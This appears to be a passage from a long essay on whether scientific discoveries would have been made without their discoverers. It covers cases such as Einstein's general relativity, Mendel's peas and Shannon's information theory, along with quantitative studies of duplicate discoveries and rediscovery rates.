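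Einstein got round the problem by assuming the principle of equivalence. In a closed box accelerating upwards far from any planet, the floor rises to meet everything inside, so a heavy ball and a light one seem to fall together. Under the principle, no experiment could distinguish this box from one standing still in a uniform gravitational field, so Einstein could work out the effects of gravity by calculating the effects of acceleration. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would follow a curved path relative to its walls, so gravity should bend light.

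Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, describes how little of the final theory this gave Einstein. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but it violated the conservation of momentum. To repair it, he had to limit the principle to infinitely small regions. He also needed a geometry of curved space-time. That summer he returned to Zürich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann was a professor of mathematics. Einstein's notebook from the following winter has an expression for curvature under the heading "Grossmann".

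The same page contains the equations that Einstein published nearly three years later, on 4 November 1915. The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn explain in *Physics Today* (2015) why he gave them up. Physicists choose convenient coordinates to check that such equations agree with Newton's when gravity is weak. Einstein treated his choice as a permanent part of the theory, and with that restriction the equations did not work for a rotating observer. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different version. According to Sauer's *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013), this version had every ingredient of the final theory except the correct field equations, which relate the curvature of space-time to the matter in it.

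In September 1915 Einstein found that the 1913 equations failed for rotation too, and in October he found a mistake in his argument that no other equations were possible. He then sent the Prussian Academy a paper on each of four consecutive Thursdays. The third explained a small turning of Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory could not. The fourth, on 25 November, gave the final equations.

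The mathematician David Hilbert had presented his own theory in Göttingen five days earlier, so the equations were long thought to be a multiple. But in the late 1990s historians found the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper. The theory in them was still limited to special coordinates, as Einstein's old one had been, and *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) points out that they do not explicitly contain the field equations. Hilbert rewrote the paper before it came out in March 1916, and *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) notes that he added a reference to Einstein's paper of 25 November. *The Relativity of Discovery* concludes that Einstein can't have taken the last step from Hilbert's note, but leaves open how much Hilbert took from Einstein. *How Hilbert has found the Einstein equations before Einstein* disagrees. It argues that Hilbert sent Einstein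 the correct equations on a postcard of about 16 November, and alleges that the proofs were forged. The postcard is lost, and the paper infers its contents from Einstein's reactions.

Even if the dissenters are right, Hilbert worked independently only on the last step. He had heard Einstein lecture on the 1913 theory for a week in the summer of 1915, and he took the idea that gravity is the curvature of space-time from Einstein. Hilbert's work is good evidence that someone would soon have found the field equations if Einstein had died in October 1915, but it is no evidence that anyone else would have begun working toward such a theory in 1907.

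Norton considers the discovery of general relativity unlike most others in physics. Experiments on electricity and magnetism had already come close to implying special relativity, whereas the main observation behind general relativity was three centuries old. This is the best argument that Einstein was alone in discovering it, and one reason people propose the theory as a test for AI. But physicists had no pressing reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity until special relativity ruled out influences that travel faster than light, so Einstein's rivals had only ten years to find a replacement. One of them, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, produced a relativistic theory of gravity, though in his theory gravity did not bend light.

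Physicists might also have reached Einstein's equations by another route. Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, compares Einstein's reasoning about energy conservation with derivations by later particle physicists, who treated gravity as a force carried by a massless particle and did not start from curved space-time. They already knew the equations, however, so it is hard to say how soon they would have found them without Einstein.

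### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), described his experiments on peas in two lectures in 1865 and a paper in 1866. When he crossed plants that always had yellow seeds with plants that always had green ones, all the offspring had yellow seeds. When these hybrids fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the seeds in the next generation were green. Mendel proposed that a hybrid carries different elements for yellow and green, and that each pollen grain or egg cell receives only one of them, at random. The chance that a seed receives green from both sides is ½ × ½, or a quarter. The other three quarters have at least one yellow element, which hides green.

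In the spring of 1900 the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported the same pattern of inheritance and said they had found it before reading Mendel. Kroeber used this as a leading example of the inevitability of discovery, but one could as easily say that Mendel was 34 years ahead of everyone else.

Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, disputes both the neglect and the rediscovery of Mendel's work. Newspapers in Brünn reported his lectures favourably, and the local society sent its journal to 138 addresses. W. O. Focke's standard 1881 book on plant hybrids cited the pea experiments 15 times. Darwin owned a copy, though some of its pages were still uncut. But those who read Mendel thought he had confirmed what they already knew, that the descendants of hybrids tend to return to the parental forms.

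The rediscoverers' independence is also doubtful. De Vries had been crossing plants for years and had seen a quarter of the offspring revert, but in 1892 he had received an article that listed Mendel's paper, and his first announcement did not mention Mendel. Correns received that announcement on 21 April 1900 and had his own paper ready by the next evening. De Vries had published first, but Correns called the result "Mendel's Law", which denied de Vries priority too. He also wrote that de Vries had, by "a strange coincidence", used Mendel's words for the dominant and recessive characters. The SHiPS Resource Center, a site for science teachers, notes that nobody knows whether Correns began his experiments before or after he found Mendel's paper, and that Tschermak did not connect the ratios with the separation of hereditary elements. Zevenhuizen (2021), in *Recognizing Mendel*, reports that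 studies of the three men's claims have reached different conclusions.

Brannigan mainly argues that the meaning of Mendel's finding changed. Mendel wrote for botanists who wanted to know whether crossing could create new species, and he ended his paper with their experiments on turning one species into another. By 1900 biologists were arguing about whether evolution works through small differences or sudden jumps. The English biologist William Bateson, who believed it works through jumps, used Mendel's separate characters to argue against his opponents. Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, goes further and calls the 1866 paper typical science for its day.

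Much of what Mendel reported was already known. Thomas Knight, John Goss and Alexander Seton had seen characters disappear and return in peas by 1824, and in 1826 Augustin Sageret found that melons inherit different characters separately. In the 1850s Johann Dzierzon, a Silesian priest, reported that hybrid queen bees produce two kinds of drone in equal numbers. But Brannigan agrees that nobody before Mendel had both measured the ratios in hybrid plants and explained them by the separation of elements in the sex cells. Correns recognised his own explanation in Mendel's paper, "so far as it was at all possible in 1866". Brannigan is therefore persuasive about why hardly anyone acted on the paper, but less so if he means that nobody later made the same discovery.

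Mendel's case partly supports both views. He seems to have been alone for at least thirty years, and his paper was too little known to have forestalled other discoverers. But by 1900 biologists had seen chromosomes divide and were looking for separate units of heredity, and at least one of the three rediscoverers probably didn't need Mendel's help to see the ratios.

### Shannon's theory of communication

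In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a theory of how fast one can send messages over a noisy channel. Its best-known formula is

$$C = W \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where *W* is the range of frequencies the channel carries, *P* the power of the signal, *N* the power of the noise, and *C* the channel's capacity in bits per second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A telephone line that carries a range of 3,000 hertz, with a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second.

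Several people discovered Shannon's formula independently. Rioul and Magossi's *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (2014) describes versions published or completed in 1948 by Norbert Wiener, William Tuller, Jacques Laplume, Charles Earp, Stanford Goldman and André Clavier. Most of them counted the levels a receiver can distinguish. If a pulse can have any voltage from −*A* to *A*, and the receiver can read it to within ±Δ, it can distinguish 1 + *A*/Δ levels. When *A* is 7Δ, there are eight levels, and each pulse carries log₂ 8, or three, bits. Tuller had finished his basic work by the spring of 1946, when he first heard of Shannon's.

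They all had the same predecessors. Harry Nyquist had shown in 1924 that the speed of telegraphy depends on the range of frequencies used, and in 1928 Ralph Hartley had proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Engineers and mathematicians had found the sampling theorem, another part of the theory, almost independently of one another (Lüke 1999). Bell Laboratories was also developing pulse-code modulation, which sends speech as a series of numbers.

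Rioul and Magossi quote one engineer who thought the times were not ripe for Shannon's theory and another who thought its time had come. The second engineer is right about the formula, but the first has a good case about the theorem behind it. Shannon proved that at every transmission rate below *C* some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that no code can do this above *C*. Counting levels does not lead to this theorem, because noise occasionally exceeds Δ. Shannon considered codes chosen at random and showed that their average error shrinks as the codes get longer. At least one code must be as good as the average, so a good code exists even if nobody knows what it is.

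Nobody is known to have found this theorem independently. Pierce (1973), who worked with Shannon, recalls in *The Early Days of Information Theory* that other engineers had useful special cases and inconclusive general theories. He had heard that Wiener thought he already knew what Shannon had done and so never found out. Wiener was probably the closest rival, so his case is some evidence that the formula would not quickly have led anyone to the theorem. Merton could reply that after 1948 no one had a reason to look for it. A contributor to a 2024 online discussion of discoveries without rivals guessed that opening and largely finishing a field like this usually takes five to ten people between five and twenty years. This fits Merton's view that one person, such as Kelvin, can do the work of several.

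### Inventions that came late

Some inventions appeared surprisingly late. Crawford (2019), a writer on the history of technology, asks why nobody built a bicycle before the nineteenth century. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a two-wheeled wooden machine that the rider steered with the front wheel and pushed along with his feet. Pedals became common only in the 1860s. John Starley's chain-driven model, with wheels of similar size, appeared in 1885, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyre in 1888.

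Bad roads are one explanation for the bicycle's late arrival, but cyclists were among those who campaigned for better ones. Another is that crop failures in 1816 made horses expensive, but Drais had been working on the problem since 1813. Crawford takes materials more seriously, because a practical bicycle probably needed light metal tubes, precise chains and rubber. A medieval carpenter could still have made Drais's machine without them. IEEE Spectrum describes that machine as too heavy and clumsy, and describes it as puzzling that improving on it took decades when locomotives were already being built.

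Crawford's own answer is partly that for centuries inventors designed four-wheeled carriages worked by the passengers, when they should have been trying to replace the horse. The carriages were too heavy to be useful. He also thinks inventors needed spare time and money, and a culture in which people expected to improve things.

The late arrival of John Kay's flying shuttle, invented in 1733, is harder to explain by a missing component. The shuttle let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord, and all Kay added was wood and string. Weavers had been throwing shuttles by hand for about five thousand years, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. The economic historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, thinks people often fail to innovate simply because it never occurs to them.

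Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery postmature if people judge in hindsight that it could have come earlier. Ogburn would have looked for the missing condition, and for the bicycle there are several candidates. The flying shuttle may have occurred to only one weaver in many millions. This counts against the idea that inventions arrive promptly once the parts and the need exist, but it doesn't show that Kay was irreplaceable in 1733, when Britain had many more people trying to improve machines.

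### Premature and unique discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that a discovery is premature, or ahead of its time, if simple logical steps cannot connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Most biochemists thought DNA was the same four units repeated, so they could not see how it might carry information. In 1950, only one of twenty essays by leading geneticists gave Avery more than a passing mention. Stent thought Mendel's case was similar, because in 1866 nobody could link Mendel's elements to anything visible in a cell.

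This explains how people can rediscover a result that has already been published. It is less convincing as an account of Avery. Joshua Lederberg, who took up bacterial genetics after reading Avery's paper, wrote a *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. If Lederberg could build on the work within two years, at least one scientist could connect it to what he knew.

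Stent also rejected the common belief that works of art are unique and scientific discoveries are not. His colleagues agreed that nobody else would have written Shakespeare's *Timon of Athens*, but thought that someone would have found the structure of DNA without Watson and Crick. Stent answered that Shakespeare had reworked an old story, and that other playwrights might have offered the same insights in a different play. Without Watson and Crick, he thought, the structure would have come out piecemeal over months or years. One person would have seen that there were two strands, another how they were bonded, and others would have published mistakes.

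Stent was probably right about DNA, but his argument is consistent with most of what Merton claimed, since the same knowledge would have come from several people a little later. Stent himself thought there was one real difference between a scientific discovery and a work of art. A scientist can restate Watson and Crick's result in a sentence without serious loss, and nobody can do that with *Timon of Athens*. Two scientists can therefore make the same discovery in different words.

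### Why a singleton is hard to prove

Contributors to the 2024 discussion proposed dozens of candidates. Some were quickly ruled out, often because someone remembered a second discoverer, but others are harder to dismiss.

| Candidate | Why it seems singular | What weakens the case |
|---|---|---|
| The round Earth | Greeks worked it out by the fourth century BC, and Chinese scholars accepted it only after Europeans brought it | Few civilisations were isolated enough to provide a test |
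| Bayes's rule for updating probabilities | It lay among Thomas Bayes's papers until after his death in 1761 | Laplace found it independently in 1774 |
| Galois's theory of equations | Évariste Galois died in 1832, and nobody reproduced it before it was published in 1846 | Augustin-Louis Cauchy was studying related mathematics |
| Genes that change position | Barbara McClintock found them in maize in the 1940s, and most geneticists dismissed her explanation | Other biologists found such elements in bacteria in the 1960s |

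One contributor objected that a singleton is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time. Even then, the neglect has to be very long to prove much. If someone else had a constant 19% chance of making Galois's discovery each year, there would still be a 5% probability of fourteen years passing without a rival. For Mendel's 34 years, the same 5% probability corresponds to an annual chance of about 8%, or an average wait of only twelve years. For five thousand years of weaving, it corresponds to about 0.06%, or an average wait of more than 1,600 years. The shuttle is therefore the strongest of these cases, although an earlier weaver may have made one that left no record, and the chance surely did not stay the same for five thousand years.

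Whether a discovery counts as a singleton also depends on how it is described, as with the telephone. The capacity formula had many discoverers, but Shannon's theory as a whole had only one, so a claim that something is a singleton should specify which result nobody else had.

Mendel, Shannon and Einstein all built on earlier work. Mendel had studied physics and mathematics in Vienna, and he bought his peas from seed dealers. Shannon took his logarithmic measure of information from Hartley, and mathematicians had already begun to treat signals as random. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Einstein was no lone genius*, stress how much of general relativity came from friends and colleagues whom most people have forgotten. But available ideas and materials do not guarantee a second discoverer, and they did not for Gray's violin. The geometry Einstein needed had been in mathematics journals for years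 when he asked Grossmann to help him find it.

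## Whether someone else would have found it

Famous multiples show that several people can have the same idea, and Mendel's case shows that decades can pass before someone else makes the same discovery. To learn which is more typical, a researcher has to choose a set of discoveries without regard to how many people made them, and then look for duplicates. The share found to have duplicates has so far ranged from one invention in five thousand to more than one in three. Most of the difference comes from which discoveries the researchers looked at, and some from what they accepted as a duplicate.

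### Scientists who came second

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether another scientist had ever beaten them to publishing a discovery. *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom 1974) reports that more than 60% said yes. Clancy gives the figure as 63% and adds that 16% had been beaten more than once.

This is weaker support for Merton than it looks, because a career contains many projects. Hagstrom also asked respondents about their current work, and 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to it. Clancy reasons that if the average respondent was halfway through a project, about 2.5% of projects end this way. That rate fits the career-long figure reasonably well, since a scientist who takes on forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being beaten to at least one of them.

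Hagstrom's survey relies on scientists' memories and on their own judgement of what counted as the same discovery. A scientist may later remember a half-formed idea as finished. But respondents could not know about rivals who had given up without publishing, so the survey could overcount or undercount duplicate discoveries.

The record is better in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and recording how they scatter X-rays. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, an international archive, which keeps it secret until the paper comes out, normally two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the upload and release dates to find teams that had finished the same structure before either could see the other's.

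In February 2012, a team at Leiden University collected X-ray data on an enzyme joined to the smaller protein that supplies it with electrons. A team at the University of California, Irvine, collected data on the same pair seven months later but worked faster, and uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June, while a journal was still reviewing the Leiden paper. The Leiden team added a passage to its paper saying that both groups had found the two proteins in essentially the same position.

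Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and a finished project had roughly a 3% chance of being beaten to the result. Clancy, using an earlier version of the study, puts the rate of independent discovery at 2.9%.

The count may include a few races between teams with different targets, because they treated two proteins as the same if they were at least 50% similar. But it leaves out teams that had not finished, as well as near ties, including pairs of papers that an editor had published side by side. In a smaller sample, where they knew when each team had collected its X-ray data, 979 teams lost after uploading a structure and 1,778 lost between collecting the data and uploading. If the same proportions hold for all the projects, about 7% of teams that had collected data lost the race. This estimate still leaves out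 teams that gave up and uploaded nothing.

The 1,778 teams are close to what Merton meant by forestalled multiples. Hill and Stein found that they took more than a year longer to publish than teams that had already finished, and tended to add more structures to their papers. Their titles were less likely to contain the word "structure" and more likely to contain words such as "function" or "mechanism". Many used the winner's published structure as a template for refining their own. Most of what they eventually published would look to a historian like a different project from the winner's, although it began as the same one.

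Merton had also used scientists' fear of rivals as evidence that rivals were close. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the biologists put the chance that a rival would publish first at about 25%. The real figure for comparable projects in the archive was 8%. The respondents may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, but many scientists probably imagine more competition than there is.

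### Matching papers and patents

In most fields nobody keeps a confidential archive of finished work, so researchers have to look for duplicates in published work. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that entered one field in several papers at once. Evolutionary medicine applies evolutionary theory to disease and often borrows from other sciences, so a new word can be a sign that someone has brought in a new idea. According to Clancy, 3,488 new terms appeared between 2007 and 2011 and reappeared in a later year. For 197 of these terms (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, and Clancy thinks the true rate is about 2 to 3%.

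Painter and colleagues examined only the five terms that appeared in every later year: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". They judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these terms to be independent, because the papers shared no authors and did not cite each other. This is good evidence that the authors were not copying, but much weaker evidence that they had made the same discovery. Biochemists had used "triglyceride" for decades, for example, and the five papers credited with introducing it included one on the lungs of rats and another on the diet of Samoans.

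Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, used citations to look for papers that reported the same finding. If later papers repeatedly cite two papers together inside one pair of brackets, the two probably reported the same finding. Bikard identified 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Clancy reports that the paired papers tend to have similar wording and to have appeared at about the same time, often back to back in the same journal. That is about one pair for every 2,700 of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but it is not a real estimate of the rate, because the method can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and three papers that cite both are available in full.

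Bikard told the magazine INSEAD Knowledge that his method relies on scientists' willingness to share credit among several teams, which they don't always do. Hill and Stein found that when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 66% of the two papers' citations. Bikard's method will miss a duplicate that everyone ignores.

Citation methods can also fail when the second team to make a discovery cites the first. Li and colleagues found their multiples with the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing its references. If later authors cite both teams' papers, the second appears to depend on the first, and its score falls. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that one such citation can move a paper from the highest possible score to the lowest. Li and colleagues kept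 only papers with high scores, so they probably missed some multiples.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a program to represent each paper by two lists of numbers, one for the work it drew on and one for the work that drew on it. They treated papers with very similar second lists as candidates for the same discovery, and found 18,417. Of the 80 they checked, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, which by their definition include one team publishing a breakthrough in two parts. Only 34 were independent, and so multiples in Merton's sense.

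Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office could hold a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds counted all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that count by about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets about 0.02%. He counts every decision as a duplicate, including the 3.5% in which the office ruled that there had been no conflict.

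But an interference happens only if both inventors apply at about the same time and neither gives way, so counting interferences leaves out inventors who drop a project after learning of a rival's patent. Clancy therefore looks at rejected applications instead. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later used about 14% as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. Other data suggest that at most 57% of such rejections defeat the whole application, so at most 8% of patents (0.14 × 0.57) had a serious duplicate in the following decade, or about 0.8% a year.

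Clancy hesitates to put much weight on this figure. Some of the rejected applicants had probably copied the earlier patent and tried to change it just enough, while other inventors had searched the records and never applied. When the Patent Office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, overlapping applications fell by only 5 to 15%. So inventors who could not have known about an earlier application account for only a small part of the overlap.

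### Famous inventions

All these figures describe ordinary work, whereas Potter (2025) looked at major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, published on his site Construction Physics. He took about 190 inventions dating from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on the world, and searched the history of each for other inventors. More than one person or group had been trying to make 105 of them (55%), and more than one had succeeded or come close for 72 (38%). (Roughly) Daily quotes his example of Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880.

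Unlike Ogburn and Thomas, Potter included inventions with only one known inventor, so he could calculate the proportion of multiples. He found no other success or near success for 118 inventions. Some of these may be forestalled multiples, and others may have had a second inventor whom historians have forgotten. But Potter's list also favours multiples, because historians have studied the inventions on it closely and are more likely to have found the losers.

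The law professor Mark Lemley had made a much stronger claim in 2012, that almost all significant new technologies had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. He wrote that singletons often came from an accident or an experimental mistake, and concluded that patent law wrongly assumes inventors work alone. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's can't support "almost all" because they contain only multiples.

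John Howells, a management scholar, and Ron Katznelson, a patent analyst, also criticised Lemley's history, arguing that he had treated people who worked on the same problem as if they had all solved it. Most light bulbs made before Edison's and Swan's, for example, burned out quickly or were too expensive to run. Edison's 1879 lamp had a thin, high-resistance carbon filament that needed little current, so a power station could supply many such lamps through affordable copper wires. As with the telephone, the number of inventors depends on how the invention is described, since far more people made a filament glow in a glass bulb than made a lamp that could light a city district. Potter made the same distinction when he counted 105 inventions with several attempts and 72 with several successes, and neither number is close to "almost all".

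His 38% is still more than ten times the rate among protein structures. The most likely reason is that more people work on problems they expect to be important. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this by predicting how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what biologists could have known beforehand. The most promising proteins drew the most competitors, and Clancy reports that the most crowded group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that two teams solved averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that often-cited scientists were more likely to have come second.

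Differences of this size could easily explain the gap. In the Poisson model, a 38% chance that at least one rival succeeds corresponds to an average of about 0.48 successful rivals, and a 2.9% chance corresponds to about 0.03. A typical famous invention would therefore need about sixteen times as many effective rivals as a typical protein, which is much less than the difference between the median and the most crowded proteins. The comparison is rough because Potter allowed rivals years to succeed, while Hill and Stein allowed only months.

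Clancy concludes that many other people were in a position to make the central discoveries in science and technology, but few were in a position to make the peripheral ones. The discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance became clear only later. In 1966 the biologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. Hardly anyone was looking for life in near-boiling water, so they had almost no competitors. Twenty years later, an enzyme from the bacterium made it practical to copy DNA automatically, and laboratories worldwide now use it.

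### How long the world would have waited

People who ask about Einstein want to know how long his discoveries would have taken without him, not whether someone would have come second within a few months. The answer depends on the *rediscovery rate*, the chance per year that someone else independently makes a given discovery. If a project takes a year, as Clancy assumes, a 2 to 3% chance of losing the race is also a 2 to 3% rediscovery rate. If the rate *r* is constant, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

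| Rediscovery rate per year | Still unmade after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the upper estimate from rejected patents) | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

At the rates measured for ordinary papers, 54 to 67% of discoveries would still not have been made after twenty years. At 10% a year, which Clancy suggests is plausible for important problems, that share would be only 12%.

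The starting figure is uncertain. Clancy points out that if a project takes two years, the same risk is spread over a longer time, and between 74 and 82% of discoveries would still be unmade after twenty years. But the 2.9% from the protein data understates the risk over a whole project, because it covers only the months between uploading a structure and publishing it. If 7% of teams lost the race during the roughly two years between collecting data and publishing, the chance of nobody else succeeding over ten such periods is 0.93^10, or 48%. Structural biologists already know which proteins nobody has solved, so the rate is probably lower in fields where the hard part is thinking of the question.

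The assumption of a constant rate matters even more over long periods. If the rate starts at 2.5% a year and stays there, 60% of discoveries are still unmade after twenty years and 28% after fifty. If it doubles every ten years, the figures are 46% and almost zero, and if it halves, they are 68% and 61%. The twenty-year estimate is therefore fairly robust, but the fifty-year estimate depends almost entirely on whether later researchers move closer to the discovery or away from it.

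A new tool can bring many undiscovered things within reach at once. In 2022 Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, made by its AI system AlphaFold, including many that no laboratory had tried to solve. The predictions are not measurements, but anyone who needed the approximate shape of an obscure protein no longer had to wait for another team to study it. By contrast, a question can disappear when people stop using the methods or theories that gave rise to it. If nobody had solved a particular problem in slide rule design by 1970, nobody was likely to solve it later.

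Discoveries also differ in how likely they are to be rediscovered and, as in the Poisson model, uneven chances leave more of them unmade. If a quarter of discoveries have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have none, the average is still 2.5%, but 78% would be unmade after twenty years, compared with 60% if all had the same chance.

### Scientists cut off from each other

A direct test would have two groups of scientists work on the same subjects without communicating. Wars have created similar conditions. As Clancy recounts, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences nearly stopped. The share of citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%.

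Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of papers into English, reduced the words to their roots, and statistically measured how similar their topics were. For each paper, they compared the five most similar titles from its own country, from allied countries and from enemy countries. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to German ones as to other American ones. During the war, similarity to enemy papers fell every year. It stopped falling after the war, when journals began to circulate again, but it didn't fully recover.

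The two sides diverged almost at once, although they had read the same journals until 1914. If the state of knowledge determined what people discovered next, they should have continued in parallel for some time. But the war could have caused this divergence even if the journals had kept arriving, because governments moved scientists into war work and each side had its own shortages. Titles also show only what a paper was about, and scientists can reach the same discovery from different topics, as Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation did.

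General relativity was developed on one side of the division created by the First World War. Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in the neutral Netherlands, passed Einstein's finished theory to Arthur Eddington in Britain in 1916. Nobody in Britain is known to have been working on anything similar. A separation of a few months is far too short to prove much, but the lack of similar British work fits the view that Einstein had no close rival among people who had not heard him lecture.

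The Cold War limited contact between Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Clancy draws on a 2012 study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran of how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1990 affected American ones. According to the study, Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems Hilbert had set in 1900 and founded a branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

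By Clancy's figures, most Soviet discoveries would have been unknown in America if the two countries had been completely isolated. But the isolation was incomplete, since American societies translated Soviet journals and some mathematicians met at conferences. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply after 1990, but the total number of American papers, and the citations they received, changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have reached America earlier, or that Americans had found them independently.

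Some discoveries were clearly made twice. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, in Leningrad, published a method for planning production with limited materials and machines. George Dantzig developed what is now called linear programming for the US Air Force in 1947, without knowing of Kantorovich's work, which did not appear in English until 1960. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved that a large class of puzzles can all be reduced to a single kind, which is the basis of the question whether P equals NP. Both problems had become important in the Soviet Union and the West, because planners needed to allocate scarce resources and computers had made it urgent to know which calculations would take too long to finish.

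These examples can't show how common such cases were. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and check how many had an American equivalent. This would measure how often important mathematics was rediscovered over several decades, which counting races between rival teams can't do.

### The Old World and the New

The longest separation was between the Americas and the rest of the world. People crossed from Asia at least fifteen thousand years ago, and the sea covered the land between the continents about eleven thousand years ago. The first Americans brought fire, stone tools and dogs, but had no crops, writing or wheels. Apart from brief contacts, such as a Norse settlement in Newfoundland, their descendants and the peoples of Europe, Asia and Africa developed separately until 1492.

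Farming began separately in the Middle East and Mexico. People in the Middle East were growing wheat and barley more than ten thousand years ago. In Mexico people grew squash at around the same time, and by about nine thousand years ago they were breeding maize from a wild grass. Farming also began separately in China, and probably in New Guinea and several other places. Painter and colleagues treat the domestication of similar crops on different continents as separate cultures solving a similar problem in a similar way.

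As far as archaeologists know, modern humans lived for about two hundred thousand years without farming, and then several unconnected groups took it up within a few thousand years of each other. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that during the last ice age the climate changed too quickly, and the air held too little carbon dioxide, for people to depend on crops. If so, the first farmers did not need shared knowledge of agriculture. They already knew a great deal about wild plants, and the change in climate made it worthwhile almost everywhere to use that knowledge for farming. This is good evidence that farming was close to inevitable once the climate allowed it.

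Writing was slower to appear. The Sumerians of Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and the Chinese, probably without outside help, by about 1200 BC. People in Mexico and Central America had writing by about 300 BC, perhaps several centuries earlier. Maya scribes, like the Sumerians, combined signs for whole words with signs for syllables. But most societies never invented a script, including the Incas, who governed millions of people with records made of knotted cords.

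Archaeologists have found the wheel on both sides of the Atlantic too, although Ogburn thought it had probably been invented only once. Wheeled carts appeared in Europe and the Middle East after about 3500 BC. In Mexico, people in the first millennium AD made small toy animals of clay that rolled on wheels and axles, but no carts, as far as anyone knows. They had no oxen or horses to pull carts. Whether this counts as the same invention depends on whether one means the wheel and axle or the cart.

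The interval of nearly three thousand years between Sumerian and Mesoamerican writing is compatible with a very low rediscovery rate. A society with a 0.1% chance of inventing writing each year would have a 95% chance of doing so within three thousand years. An invention can therefore be very likely eventually but very unlikely within any one person's lifetime. People in the Americas had not developed iron smelting before Europeans arrived. In the Old World, it came long after people had learned to work copper and bronze. The Americas might have developed it with another two thousand years, but historians can no longer find out.

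### Fields that lost their leaders

If someone else would have made a great scientist's discoveries, a field should recover quickly from the scientist's death. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, has tested this with eminent American researchers in medicine and biology who died while still active. In 2010 he, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang reported that after 112 such deaths, the dead scientists' co-authors published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for journal quality, and did not recover. The loss was greatest for co-authors who worked on similar ideas, so it probably came from losing the scientists' ideas rather than their help with grants or introductions.

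In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their fields. As earlier work had found, the star's collaborators published much less in the field after the death. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from other fields and drew on different earlier papers.

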